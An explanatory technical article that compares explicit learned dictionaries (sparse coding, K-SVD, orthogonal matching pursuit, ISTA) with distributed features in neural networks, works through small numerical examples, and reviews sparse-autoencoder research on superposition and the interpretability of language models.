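# Explicit Learned Dictionaries Compared with Distributed Neural Features

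## What atoms and distributed features are

A learned dictionary is a set of vectors, called atoms, that an algorithm fits to data so that each data point is a weighted sum of only a few of them. The method developed in signal processing and vision research, where the data were often small patches of photographs, and it is attractive partly because a person can examine each atom individually. A deep neural network also turns each input into a list of numbers, but nobody decides beforehand what each number should represent, and a person who inspects them one at a time often can't tell what they mean. Researchers have recently begun training dictionaries on these numbers in language models, hoping to break them into parts that people can interpret.

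### Dictionaries and codes

Let $x$ be a data point with $n$ entries, such as the 256 grey values of a 16-by-16-pixel patch. A dictionary is a matrix $D$ whose columns are the atoms. A code for $x$ is a vector $z$, with one coefficient per atom, such that $x \approx Dz$. The code is sparse when most of its coefficients are zero, and the dictionary is overcomplete when it has more atoms than $x$ has entries.

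If there are exactly $n$ atoms, all of length 1 and at right angles to each other, each point has one code, and each coefficient is the inner product of the point with the corresponding atom. *Dictionaries for Sparse Representation Modeling* (Rubinstein, Bruckstein and Elad, 2010) explains that with an overcomplete dictionary, infinitely many codes rebuild the same point, so one needs a rule for choosing among them. The usual rule is to choose the code with the fewest non-zero coefficients (the ℓ0 measure) or the smallest sum of their absolute values (ℓ1). Searching for this code is called sparse coding.

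Three atoms in the plane are enough to see it happen. Take (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the point (3, 4). One code uses 3 of the first atom and 4 of the second. Another uses 5 of the third and nothing else, since 5 × 0.6 = 3 and 5 × 0.8 = 4. Both belong to a whole line of codes: for any number $t$, the coefficients $(3-0.6t,\; 4-0.8t,\; t)$ rebuild the point exactly. Counting non-zeros selects $t=5$, with one atom instead of two or three. The ℓ1 cost agrees, falling steadily from 7 at $t=0$ to 5 at $t=5$ and rising after that. (Plain inner products would give the coefficients 3, 4 and 5, and the three atoms scaled by those add up to (6, 8), which is not the point at all.)

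The sparsest reconstruction isn't always unique. No single atom can reconstruct the point (3, 1), but any two of the three atoms can do so exactly, so counting atoms leaves a three-way tie. Of the three combinations, 2.25 of the first atom plus 1.25 of the third has the smallest ℓ1 norm. Whether that is the right reading depends on whether the data arose from a few atoms at a time, which is an assumption the algebra cannot verify.

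### Local and distributed representations

The contrasting idea of distributed features goes back to *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986). In a local representation, each unit of a network stands for one thing, so one unit is on for "chimpanzee" and another for "gorilla". In a distributed representation, a pattern of activity over many units stands for each thing, and each unit takes part in many such patterns.

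Part of their case for the second scheme was that it generalises. When a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, it changes the connections leading out of the chimpanzee pattern. The gorilla pattern uses many of the same units, so the network's predictions about gorillas change too. A local scheme needs an extra mechanism to generalise this way.

The other part was efficiency. Suppose each unit switches on whenever a point in a $k$-dimensional space falls inside that unit's zone. If the zones are small and do not overlap, the accuracy with which $n$ units locate the point grows only as the $k$-th root of $n$. If the zones are large and overlap, with radius $r$, accuracy is proportional to $n r^{k-1}$, so in six dimensions doubling the radius makes the encoding 32 times as accurate. Larger zones make each unit less specific but make the combination of active units far more specific. This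 works only if few points are present at once, because many points switch on so many units that different sets of points become indistinguishable.

Hinton and colleagues granted that a local unit helps the theorist because its meaning is known. They also warned that this understanding is often illusory if behaviour depends on the whole pattern of interacting influences, and the same warning applies to a labelled atom. Distributed representations can also be interpretable. Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, showed that a network can learn such representations for itself, and some of its units came to encode features that a person could interpret.

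A sparse code over a large dictionary falls between a local and a distributed representation. Each input activates several coefficients, so the code is not local, but the active coefficients are few enough to list. Researchers hope that each one has a meaning by itself.

### Why a hidden unit need not be readable

Suppose a network has a linear hidden layer, $h = Wx$, followed by an output layer, $y = Vh$. The first hidden unit measures how dog-like a picture is, and the second measures how red it is. If we multiply the hidden layer by a rotation $R$ and the next layer's weights by its inverse, the output becomes $VR^{-1}RWx = VWx$, which is unchanged for every input. But with a rotation of 45 degrees, the first unit now carries (dog − red)/√2 and the second (dog + red)/√2, and neither has a clear meaning. Because the two versions always produce the same outputs, training for accuracy alone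 does not favor the readable one.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) say in *Toy Models of Superposition* that such a layer has no privileged basis, meaning that its individual units are no more special than any other directions. Their examples are word embeddings (the vectors a language model uses to represent words) and the residual stream (the running vector that each transformer layer reads from and adds to).

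Most networks also contain layers that apply a nonlinear function to each unit separately, and these layers remove nearly all of this freedom. The most common such function, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero, so it sends both (1, −1) and (1, −2) to (1, 0). If the two points are first rotated by 45 degrees, ReLU sends them to about (1.41, 0) and (2.12, 0) instead. The next layer's weights can no longer undo the rotation, because a linear map that takes (1.41, 0) back to (1, 0) takes (2.12, 0) to (1.5, 0).

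*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) identifies which invertible linear maps pass through an activation function. For ReLU, these maps can only reorder the units and rescale each by a positive number. For GELU and SiLU, two smoother functions common in language models, *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that the maps can only reorder the units; gated layers such as SwiGLU also allow rescaling by positive or negative factors.

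This visibly affects how easily single units can be interpreted. Godfrey and colleagues counted the units in a layer of ResNet-50, an image classifier, whose activity lined up with a labelled visual concept, and found fewer after rotating the layer. In a version of the network without the ReLU at that point, rotation made no difference, although that version had far fewer matching units in any basis. So the nonlinearity seems to align some concepts with single units.

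It does not pull all of them. The same researchers joined the early layers of one image network to the late layers of another, trained from a different random start, using a connecting layer that could only reorder units and rescale them by positive factors. For most layers, accuracy fell by somewhat less than 10%. It hardly fell when the connecting layer could also mix units. Two networks with the same architecture and task evidently do not have the same units in a different order.

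### Superposition and concepts as directions

A rotation mixes two concepts over two units, and rotating back separates them. Superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than a layer has dimensions, is harder to reverse because the features' directions must overlap. "Feature" has no settled definition, but Elhage and colleagues roughly mean a property of the input to which a large enough network would reliably devote a unit. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* quotes a glossary by the researcher Neel Nanda that distinguishes rotation from superposition. Even without superposition, units can respond to several unrelated things because the interpretable directions are not the standard axes. For a rotated layer, $n$ well-chosen directions are enough, while a layer in superposition needs an overcomplete dictionary.

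Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in a very small network that had to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them through a ReLU. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept only the two most important ones, at right angles to each other. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

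Neighbouring directions in the pentagon have a cosine of about 0.31, and all other pairs have a cosine of about −0.81. If one feature is active with strength 1, inner products give false readings of 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two features. The pentagon still works because the ReLU removes the negative readings and a small constant subtracted beforehand removes the positive ones, though the subtraction also shrinks the true reading a little. The scheme fails once several features are active together, because the false readings add up. Hinton and colleagues had said that their overlapping zones also work only for a few things at once.

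Two dimensions leave little room for superposition, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions in $n$ dimensions grows exponentially with $n$, so a large network has enormous room for it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number of storable features remains exponential even when a later layer must be able to read each one linearly.

It is less certain whether large language models use superposition. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still class it as a hypothesis for these models. They point out that units can respond to unrelated things for other reasons, even in a network with enough units for all its features. They also note that dictionary methods can find interpretable features where there is no superposition. A successful dictionary is therefore weaker evidence for superposition than it may seem.

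Superposition in this form assumes that concepts are directions, an idea called the linear representation hypothesis. If features have strengths $z_1, z_2, \ldots$, the layer's activations are the sum of the features' directions, each multiplied by its strength. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) writes this as $f(x) = Az(x)$ with a sparse, non-negative $z$. This is the dictionary equation with activations in place of data, which is why people who believe the hypothesis use dictionaries.

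The classic evidence for the linear representation hypothesis is that subtracting the word vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector near "queen". But Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, report that GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, scored 75% on analogies of this kind and below 30% on a larger test. They follow earlier work in separating a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every feature is a direction, from a weak one, in which some are. As evidence against the strong version, they list language models that represent the days of the week in a circle and recurrent networks that encode a token's position by magnitude, in concentric shells. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong version "almost certainly false" for transformers.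 Many examples support the weak version, but hardly any finding could refute it.

Linear readouts sometimes appear to fail because they target the wrong concept. In a model trained on records of the board game Othello, a linear readout distinguished black pieces from white with only 62 to 75% accuracy, but distinguished the current player's pieces from the opponent's with 99% accuracy. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about linearity means little unless it specifies the model, layer, feature and dataset.

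### Dictionaries from formulas and from training

Signal processing researchers faced a similar choice between structure and fit long before anyone applied dictionaries to neural networks. An analytic dictionary comes from a formula. The Fourier dictionary consists of sine waves of different frequencies, and a wavelet dictionary consists of shifted and stretched copies of one short wave. Rubinstein and colleagues list the advantages of using a formula: proofs of optimality, bounds on the error, and fast algorithms that avoid multiplying by the full matrix. But the dictionary can only be as good as the mathematical model of the data behind it. Wavelets, for example, are provably optimal for one-dimensional signals that are smooth apart from a finite number of jumps. Images don't fit that model because their jumps run along edges, and the JPEG2000 image format, which uses wavelets, is known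 for ringing artefacts at those edges.

A trained dictionary learns its atoms from examples. According to Rubinstein and colleagues, such dictionaries gave the best results of their day in many applications, but they lacked the inner structure and fast algorithms of analytic dictionaries. Because they were slow to apply, they suited only fairly small signals, such as image patches. Some designs compromise between formulas and training. Curvelets, which are defined by formulas, handle edges with long, thin atoms that follow smooth curves. Other dictionaries have the form $D = BA$, where $B$ is a fast analytic dictionary and $A$ is a sparse matrix learned from data.

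Even among explicit dictionaries, learning the atoms from data makes them somewhat less transparent. A learned atom is explicit in the sense that one can print it out, but no formula defines its purpose.

The experiment that made trained atoms famous suggested that atoms may not need to be defined by a formula. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, Olshausen and Field (1996) trained 192 atoms on patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American Northwest. One term of the objective penalised errors in rebuilding the patch, and the other penalised codes that spread activity over many coefficients. Neither term was specific to edges or vision. After about 400,000 patch presentations, most atoms had become short bars and edges, each with one location in the patch, one orientation and a limited range of spatial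 frequencies. Cells in the first visual area of the mammalian brain respond to the same kind of pattern.

The atoms resembled the cells closely but not exactly. Their bandwidth averaged 1.1 octaves, against roughly 1.5 for the cells, and their ratio of length to width was 1.3, against about 2. Training also made the codes sparser. The average entropy of a coefficient fell from 4.6 to 4.0 bits, with a reconstruction error of 10% of the image variance. Olshausen and Field had first tested the algorithm on artificial images composed of known sparse parts, and it recovered those parts. This test is important because nobody knows the true parts of a photograph. Principal component analysis, the standard method for finding directions of greatest variance, had not produced localised atoms from patches of photographs.

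The dictionary has 192 atoms and each patch has 256 pixels, so by that count the dictionary is not overcomplete. The algorithm allowed for overcomplete dictionaries, and Olshausen and Field studied that case the following year in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997).

### Where a dictionary can sit

Olshausen and Field applied their dictionary to raw data, so each atom has the same form as the data. An atom for 16 by 16 patches is itself a 16 by 16 picture. A viewer can see at a glance that it is a slanted edge, but not whether it is useful.

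A dictionary can also be part of a network's weights, as in an unrolled network, whose layers are the steps of a sparse coding algorithm. The network's output then depends on the codes, so constraining or changing an atom changes what the network does and may reduce its accuracy. Atoms that act on pixels can still be viewed as images. Atoms in later layers combine the previous layer's coefficients, so a reader has to trace them back to the pixels to interpret them.

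The third place is on the activations of an already trained network. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) learned three dictionaries, of about 1, 4 and 34 million atoms, from the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn the dictionary and predict the codes in one pass. On average, fewer than 300 atoms were active for each token (a word or piece of a word), and together these accounted for at least 65% of the variance of the activations. Learning a dictionary this way does not change the language model, so its performance does not suffer. But nothing guarantees that the dictionary has captured what the model uses, and the model still computes with the variance that the dictionary leaves unexplained.

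An atom of this kind is a column of numbers, one for each dimension of the residual stream, so it is itself a pattern over many units. A reader can't tell what it represents from the numbers alone. Templeton and colleagues interpreted their atoms by searching a large body of text for the passages that activated each one most strongly. For atom 31,164,353 of the largest dictionary, these passages were about the Golden Gate Bridge. The atom also became active on pictures of the bridge, although they had trained the dictionary only on text. The label "Golden Gate Bridge" is an inference from examples, and further examples can overturn it.

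## Learning the atoms and computing the codes

The examples so far took the dictionary as given. Learning one is harder, because the algorithm starts with only the data points and has to find the atoms and the codes together. If the points are the columns of a matrix $X$ and their codes are the columns of $Z$, the problem is

$$\min_{D,\,Z}\ \|X-DZ\|_F^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|d_j\|_2=1 \text{ for every atom and } \|z_i\|_0\le k \text{ for every code.}$$

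The objective is to minimise the sum of the squared errors over all points. The sparsity budget $k$ is the maximum number of atoms each point may use. Atoms have length 1 to fix their scale, since doubling an atom and halving its coefficients leaves the reconstruction unchanged.

Even when the dictionary is known, finding the best code for a single point is NP-hard, so nobody expects to find an algorithm that is fast in every case. Choosing 20 atoms out of 4,096 already allows about $10^{54}$ combinations. *DB-KSVD* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) describes how the classical algorithms avoid this search by alternating between two easier steps, finding approximate codes for the current dictionary and then improving the dictionary for those codes.

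### Finding the codes for a fixed dictionary

Orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) builds a code one atom at a time:

1. Start with the whole point as the residual, the part still to explain.
2. Take the inner product of the residual with every atom, and select the atom with the largest absolute value.
3. Refit the coefficients of all the atoms selected so far by least squares.
4. Subtract the new reconstruction from the point to get the new residual. Go back to step 2 unless the code has $k$ atoms or the residual is small enough.

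For the three atoms from the earlier example, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the inner products with the point (2, 3) are 2, 3 and 3.6, so OMP selects the third atom with coefficient 3.6. This leaves a residual of (−0.16, 0.12), which the first atom matches best. Refitting both coefficients gives −0.25 of the first atom and 3.75 of the third, which rebuild the point exactly. Plain matching pursuit takes less computation because it skips the refit. It keeps the 3.6 and adds −0.16 of the first atom, which leaves an error of 0.12.

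OMP never drops an atom it has selected, so a bad first choice can worsen the final approximation. Suppose the atoms are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (2, 2, 1)/3, and the point is (1, 1, 0). The first two atoms rebuild the point exactly, but the third has the largest inner product with it, 4/3 against 1 for each of the others. Limited to two atoms, OMP selects the third and then one of the others, leaving a tenth of the point's squared length unexplained. OMP provably avoids such mistakes when the atoms overlap little and the true code uses few enough of them.

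The iterative soft thresholding algorithm (ISTA) replaces the count of atoms with the ℓ1 cost, minimising $\tfrac12\|x-Dz\|_2^2+\lambda\|z\|_1$, where $\lambda$ sets the price of using a coefficient. It adjusts all the coefficients at once by repeating

$$z \leftarrow S_{\eta\lambda}\big(z+\eta D^\top(x-Dz)\big),\qquad S_\theta(u)=\operatorname{sign}(u)\max(|u|-\theta,\,0).$$

The expression inside the brackets moves each coefficient in the direction that reduces the reconstruction error, with step size $\eta$. The soft threshold $S_\theta$ then moves every coefficient towards zero by $\theta$ and sets those with magnitude at most $\theta$ to exactly zero. A safe step size is 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue of $D^\top D$. For the three atoms in the plane this eigenvalue is 2, so $\eta=0.5$.

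Take the point (3, 4) with $\lambda=0.2$. Starting from zero, the first step gives (1.4, 1.9, 2.4) and the second gives (1.38, 1.89, 2.42). The first two coefficients keep falling by less than 0.02 per step while the third rises, and it takes more than a hundred steps to reach the answer, (0, 0, 4.8). The answer uses the right atom, but its coefficient should be 5. The ℓ1 penalty always shrinks coefficients like this, because making a coefficient slightly smaller reduces the penalty by more than it increases the error.

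### Updating the atoms

The Method of Optimal Directions (MOD) updates the whole dictionary at once. With the codes $Z$ fixed, the best $D$ is the ordinary least-squares solution $D=XZ^\top(ZZ^\top)^{-1}$. MOD then rescales each atom to length 1.

K-SVD, which Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein published in 2006, updates one atom at a time, together with its coefficients. To update atom $j$, it takes only the points whose codes use that atom and subtracts the contributions of all the other atoms. This leaves a matrix of errors to be fitted with atom $j$ alone. The singular value decomposition (the SVD in the name) gives the best approximation of this matrix by one direction with one coefficient per point. That direction becomes the new atom. Because K-SVD leaves out the points that did not use the atom, their coefficients for that atom stay at zero and the codes stay sparse.

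One round can be done by hand for the points (7, 6), (9, 2), (4, 5) and (−4, 5), with a budget of one atom per point and the starting atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1). The coding step assigns each point the atom with which it has the larger inner product in absolute value, so the first two points use (1, 0) and the other two use (0, 1).

To update the first atom, put its two points side by side as columns and multiply this matrix by its transpose:

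$$\begin{pmatrix}7&9\\6&2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}7&6\\9&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}130&60\\60&40\end{pmatrix}.$$

The new atom is the eigenvector of this product with the largest eigenvalue. The product sends (2, 1) to (320, 160), which is 160 times (2, 1), and its other eigenvalue is only 10. The new atom is therefore (2, 1)/√5, or about (0.89, 0.45). The same calculation for the second atom gives a diagonal matrix with entries 32 and 50, so that atom stays at (0, 1).

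| Point | Atom | Coefficient before | Squared error before | Coefficient after | Squared error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (7, 6) | first | 7 | 36 | 8.94 | 5 |
| (9, 2) | first | 9 | 4 | 8.94 | 5 |
| (4, 5) | second | 5 | 16 | 5 | 16 |
| (−4, 5) | second | 5 | 16 | 5 | 16 |

The total error falls from 72 to 42, although the error of (9, 2) rises slightly. MOD would have reduced the total only to 44.3, because it keeps the old coefficients 7 and 9 while it moves the atom. The next coding step reassigns the point (4, 5) to the first atom, because its inner product is now 5.81 with that atom and 5 with the second. This lowers the total error to 33.2.

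The Stanford AI Lab describes K-SVD as a generalisation of k-means clustering in which a point can belong to several clusters at once. Like k-means, K-SVD can settle on a poor solution that no single step improves, so the result depends on the starting atoms.

### From a search to a single pass

ISTA's hundred steps are a nuisance when there are millions of points to encode. But each step has a familiar form. Multiplying out the brackets turns it into

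$$z\leftarrow S_\theta(Wx+Gz),\qquad W=\eta D^\top,\quad G=I-\eta D^\top D,\quad \theta=\eta\lambda,$$

which is a linear map followed by a nonlinear function applied to each coefficient separately, exactly like a layer of a neural network. Gregor and LeCun (2010), in *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*, stacked a small fixed number of these steps and treated $W$, $G$ and $\theta$ as trainable weights. They trained the resulting network to predict the codes that a full search would find. It can take short cuts that work for the kind of data it has seen, so it needs far fewer steps than ISTA, which has to work for any input.

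This is an unrolled network. If $W$ and $G$ are free parameters, they need not correspond to any dictionary, which makes the network less transparent. Other designs avoid this by training $D$ itself and computing $W$ and $G$ from it.

A sparse autoencoder keeps only the first step. Starting from $z=0$, the term $Gz$ vanishes and one linear map and a threshold remain. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, write the two halves of an SAE as

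$$z=\sigma(W_e x+b_e),\qquad \hat x=W_d z+b_d,$$

where $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU and the columns of $W_d$ are the atoms. Gradient descent trains both halves together to make $\hat x$ close to $x$ while keeping $z$ sparse. On the point (3, 4), ISTA's first step left all three atoms active. An SAE can do better than that because training can choose $W_e$ freely, but it has no second step in which to correct a mistake.

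SAEs and ordinary networks both learn by backpropagation, but they backpropagate different errors. For one point, the gradient of the squared reconstruction error with respect to the dictionary is $-2(x-Dz)z^\top$. With the code held fixed, an atom whose coefficient is zero doesn't move, and each active atom moves along the unexplained part of the input, $x-Dz$. In a classifier with a hidden layer $h=Wx$, the gradient with respect to $W$ is $\delta x^\top$, where $\delta$ measures how the classification loss responds to a change in each hidden unit. This error doesn't depend on whether the layer could rebuild its input or on how many units are active. Training keeps a feature only if it helps predict the labels, whether or not a person could interpret it. An unrolled network trained on a task, such as removing noise from photographs, falls between these cases, because the task loss changes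 the atoms but the pursuit steps still force the codes to be sparse.

### Three ways to make the codes sparse

SAEs differ mainly in how they choose which coefficients to set to zero. If the encoder only takes inner products with the atoms, the point (3, 4) gives 3, 4 and 5, but the correct code is (0, 0, 5).

- An L1 SAE adds $\lambda\sum_j|z_j|$ to its loss and usually applies a ReLU after a trainable bias. With a bias of −3.5 the readings become (0, 0.5, 1.5). The bias has removed one wrong atom, but it has also shrunk the right one.
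- A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each unit and passes every reading above it unchanged. A threshold of 3.5 gives (0, 4, 5), so there is no shrinkage, but the second atom is still active. A small change in the threshold usually changes no output at all, so ordinary gradients cannot train it and the training procedure has to approximate them.
- A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest readings and sets the rest to zero. With $k=1$ it gives (0, 0, 5).

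TopK sets the exact number of active atoms without a penalty, but it uses the same number for every input, so simple inputs get more atoms than they need and complicated ones may get too few. BatchTopK sets the total across a batch instead, so the number can vary between inputs. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, reports that BatchTopK reconstructs activations more accurately than TopK. It also reports mixed results between BatchTopK and JumpReLU on how much using the reconstructed activations worsens a language model's predictions.

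The most direct comparison of L1 and TopK uses artificial data, where the true features are known. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) trained both on the same activations, with about four active atoms per input. In each of three runs, TopK recovered all 22 features that the small source network represented well, while L1 recovered 77% on average. TopK also reconstructed the activations more accurately at every sparsity level tested. These results favor TopK over L1, at least when $k$ is well chosen.

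### What a single pass can miss

An SAE trains one encoder to compute the codes for all inputs rather than optimising each code separately, which statisticians call amortisation. The encoder's codes may have a higher loss than the best codes for the same dictionary, and the average difference is the amortisation gap. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) states that the gap closes only if the encoder is expressive enough, and trained well enough, to return an optimal code for every activation.

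The three atoms in the plane show how an encoder can fail even with perfect training. Suppose every data point is a positive multiple of one atom, so the correct code always has one non-zero coefficient. The unit for the third atom, (0.6, 0.8), must then output zero on every positive multiple of (1, 0) and (0, 1). This requires both of its weights and its bias to be zero or negative, so it also outputs zero on every positive multiple of its own atom. OMP solves the same problem in one step. So does TopK with $k=1$, because it compares the units with one another instead of giving each its own threshold.

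O'Neill and colleagues prove a general version. They consider cases with more features than input dimensions, where at least two features are active at once but the features are sparse enough for a search to recover. In these cases, an encoder that applies a linear map and then a nonlinear function to each unit always has a gap, because the linear map's outputs lie in a subspace with no more dimensions than the input, and a function that acts on one unit at a time cannot map them to all the correct sparse codes.

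To measure the gap, they generated data from 16 features in 8 dimensions, with 3 active at a time. When the methods had to learn both the dictionary and the codes, searching for each input's codes gave a correlation with the true codes over 10% higher than the SAE's. The gap widened with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions and 20 active. Adding a hidden layer to the SAE's encoder helped clearly when the true codes or the true dictionary were available during training, but only slightly when both were unknown.

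The results on a real language model were less clear. O'Neill and colleagues learned 16,896 atoms from one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. The encoder with the additional layer had a lower normalised squared error than the SAE (0.055 against 0.061) and used fewer active atoms (about 31 against 36), but it left more atoms unused (22% against 11%). The search had a larger error, 0.070, but used only about 19 atoms after they discarded tiny coefficients. We can't use these results to rank the search against the other two methods, because it used far fewer atoms and, as they acknowledge, they had not tuned it well.

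It is also debatable whether closing the gap is desirable. The Stanford AI Lab quotes an objection that Bricken and colleagues raised in 2023, when they chose SAEs over the classical algorithms for studying language models. They worried that a powerful search might be "too strong" and find features in the activations that the model has no way to use. O'Neill and colleagues reply that several rounds of attention and nonlinear layers produced those activations, so limiting the encoder to one linear map seems too strict. Settling the matter requires evidence about what the model does with a feature. Lamsiyah and colleagues also note that a more accurate search does not show that its codes correspond to the intended linguistic features.

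### Running the classical algorithms on network activations

Bricken and colleagues' other reason for choosing SAEs was that they scale easily to very large datasets. This was a strong argument in 2023, because earlier implementations of K-SVD had handled only hundreds of dimensions and tens of thousands of points. It has become much weaker since Valentin and colleagues developed a faster version, DB-KSVD. They used it to learn 4,096 atoms from 2.6 million activations of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, with 2,304 dimensions and up to 20 atoms per activation. This took about 8 minutes, and they estimate that the original algorithm would have taken over 30 days.

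DB-KSVD gets most of its speed from avoiding repeated work. Matching pursuit needs the inner product of every atom with each new residual. DB-KSVD computes $D^\top D$ and $D^\top X$ once, so each pursuit step only has to find the largest entry in a list and subtract a multiple of a stored column. For the dictionary update, it calculates only the leading singular vector instead of the full decomposition. It also processes the data in batches of 65,536 points and updates many atoms in parallel, while K-SVD updates them one at a time. The parallel updates make the algorithm slightly different from K-SVD, but Valentin and colleagues found that they hardly slowed convergence. With 4,096 atoms, however, raising the budget $k$ from 20 to 80 increased the time per batch from about 5 seconds to 338 seconds.

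On SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs, DB-KSVD did better than the basic ReLU SAE on nearly every measure and was competitive with newer SAEs. It did worse only on a test of how well a short description predicts when an atom is active. The results were also close on activations of the vision model DINOv2-B. DB-KSVD explained 82% of the variance and the SAE 79%, but DB-KSVD's single best atom predicted labelled concepts with 89% accuracy, compared with 93% for the SAE's.

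Valentin and colleagues suggest that two such different algorithms get similar scores because both are close to the limit of what is possible. That may be right, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds. Both algorithms solve nearly the same problem, so any flaw in how that problem is formulated would affect both. Matching pursuit is also one of the cruder searches, so the similar scores don't rule out gains from a better one. The result does show that SAEs are no longer the only practical choice at this scale.

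DB-KSVD also had its own fault, in that many of its atoms were nearly identical to another atom, especially at small $k$. Valentin and colleagues think this may explain the lower scores for descriptions, since a concept that two atoms share is harder to describe from either one.

### Choosing the sparsity budget

All of these methods require someone to choose how sparse the codes should be, through $k$, $\lambda$ or a threshold. The Stanford AI Lab advises considering the data first, since a question on the programming site Stack Overflow probably involves fewer concepts than a scientific paper. This gives a rough idea at best, and choosing the sparsity by reconstruction error leads to the wrong setting. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* varied the budget of its TopK SAEs and counted a feature as recovered if some atom had a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with it.

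| Active atoms per input | Reconstruction loss | Share of features recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.01064 | 100% |
| 6 | 0.00166 | 53% |
| 9 | 0.00060 | 23% |
| 13 | 0.00031 | 11% |

Going from 4 atoms to 13 reduced the loss by a factor of 34 but eliminated nearly nine-tenths of the features. With a real language model, researchers have only the loss to go by, and choosing by loss here would have selected the worst dictionary in the table.

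*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar collapse when the number of active features varied between samples. Lamsiyah and colleagues give the details. The data had 128 features in 42 dimensions; half the samples combined 3 features and the other half combined 20. A TopK SAE with 8,192 atoms recovered 98.4% of the features at $k=20$, but only 24.2% at $k=30$ and 23.4% at $k=50$. These figures again use a cosine threshold of 0.9; the results differed at 0.8.

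Recovery drops sharply once $k$ exceeds 20, the true maximum number of features in a sample. At $k=20$, samples with 3 features already had 17 atoms too many, yet recovery was still nearly perfect. From 21 upwards, every sample has spare atoms, which probably reduce the error without matching any feature. With 8,192 random atoms in 42 dimensions, 42 of them could almost certainly rebuild any given sample exactly, so at $k=50$ a good reconstruction doesn't require the atoms to match the features.

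Chen and colleagues explain feature recovery by how often each unit is active. In their experiments, a unit learned a feature reliably only if it was active about as often as the feature occurred, or somewhat more often. The range of frequencies that worked was wide when the features were nearly perpendicular and narrow when there were many more features than dimensions. TopK and L1 control this frequency only indirectly. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) illustrates this problem using artificial data with about 20 active features per input. When some features were much more common than others, all four types of SAE it tested, including TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, captured only the most common ones.

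Chen and colleagues' own method, Group Bias Adaptation, directly controls how often units activate. It divides them into groups with different target frequencies, for example from 10% down to 0.01%. During training, it lowers the bias of any unit that is active too often and raises the bias of any that is almost never active. On the data with 3 or 20 features per sample, where each feature occurred in about 9% of samples, it recovered all the features when the targets ranged from 0.1% to 50%, but only 3.9% of them when the highest target was 1%. The method requires a guess about the range of feature frequencies instead of the number of active features. A wide range is easier to get right than a single number, but a range that missed the true frequency led to worse recovery than any of the TopK budgets in that comparison.

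## Building constraints into the atoms

The algorithms described so far can place atoms anywhere, as long as each has length 1. A designer who knows something about the data can restrict the atoms further. These restrictions can never lower the smallest error attainable on the training data, and they usually raise it, so their benefit has to be better results on new data, faster computation, less storage or atoms that are easier to read.

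### Length, sign and overlap

Requiring each atom to have unit norm, $\|d_j\|_2=1$, does not worsen the fit. After each update, the algorithm divides the atom by its length and multiplies the atom's coefficients by the same number, which leaves the reconstruction unchanged. In *Double Sparsity*, Rubinstein, Zibulevsky and Elad describe the constraint as a convenience with no practical effect on the result. That is true if the sparsity budget limits the number of atoms used. With an ℓ1 penalty, however, an algorithm without this constraint could make every atom a thousand times longer and every coefficient a thousand times smaller, which would nearly eliminate the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

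Non-negativity can apply to the codes alone or to the atoms as well. If the codes must be non-negative, ISTA's soft threshold becomes $\max(u-\theta,0)$, which is a ReLU with a bias. In the earlier example, OMP rebuilt the point (2, 3) with 3.75 of the atom (0.6, 0.8) and then corrected the excess with −0.25 of (1, 0). A non-negative code uses 3.33 of (0.6, 0.8) and 0.33 of (0, 1), without subtracting anything. However, it needs separate atoms for a pattern and its negative, such as an edge that is light on the left and dark on the right, and the reverse edge.

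If the atoms must be non-negative too, the method is called non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF). One standard algorithm updates the dictionary by

$$D\leftarrow D\odot\frac{XZ^\top}{DZZ^\top},$$

where $\odot$ and the fraction work entry by entry, and updates the codes in a similar way. Each step multiplies an entry by a ratio of non-negative numbers, so no entry can become negative. Atoms can't cancel one another, which suits counts, spectra and other data whose sources only add up. But no such dictionary can rebuild the point (−4, 5) from the K-SVD example. (A stricter relative of this constraint keeps every atom inside the convex hull of the data, so that it is a weighted average of real data points.)

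A designer can also discourage atoms from resembling one another, which was the fault that Valentin and colleagues found in their fast version of K-SVD. The usual way is to add a penalty to the loss:

$$\gamma\sum_{i\ne j}(d_i^\top d_j)^2 .$$

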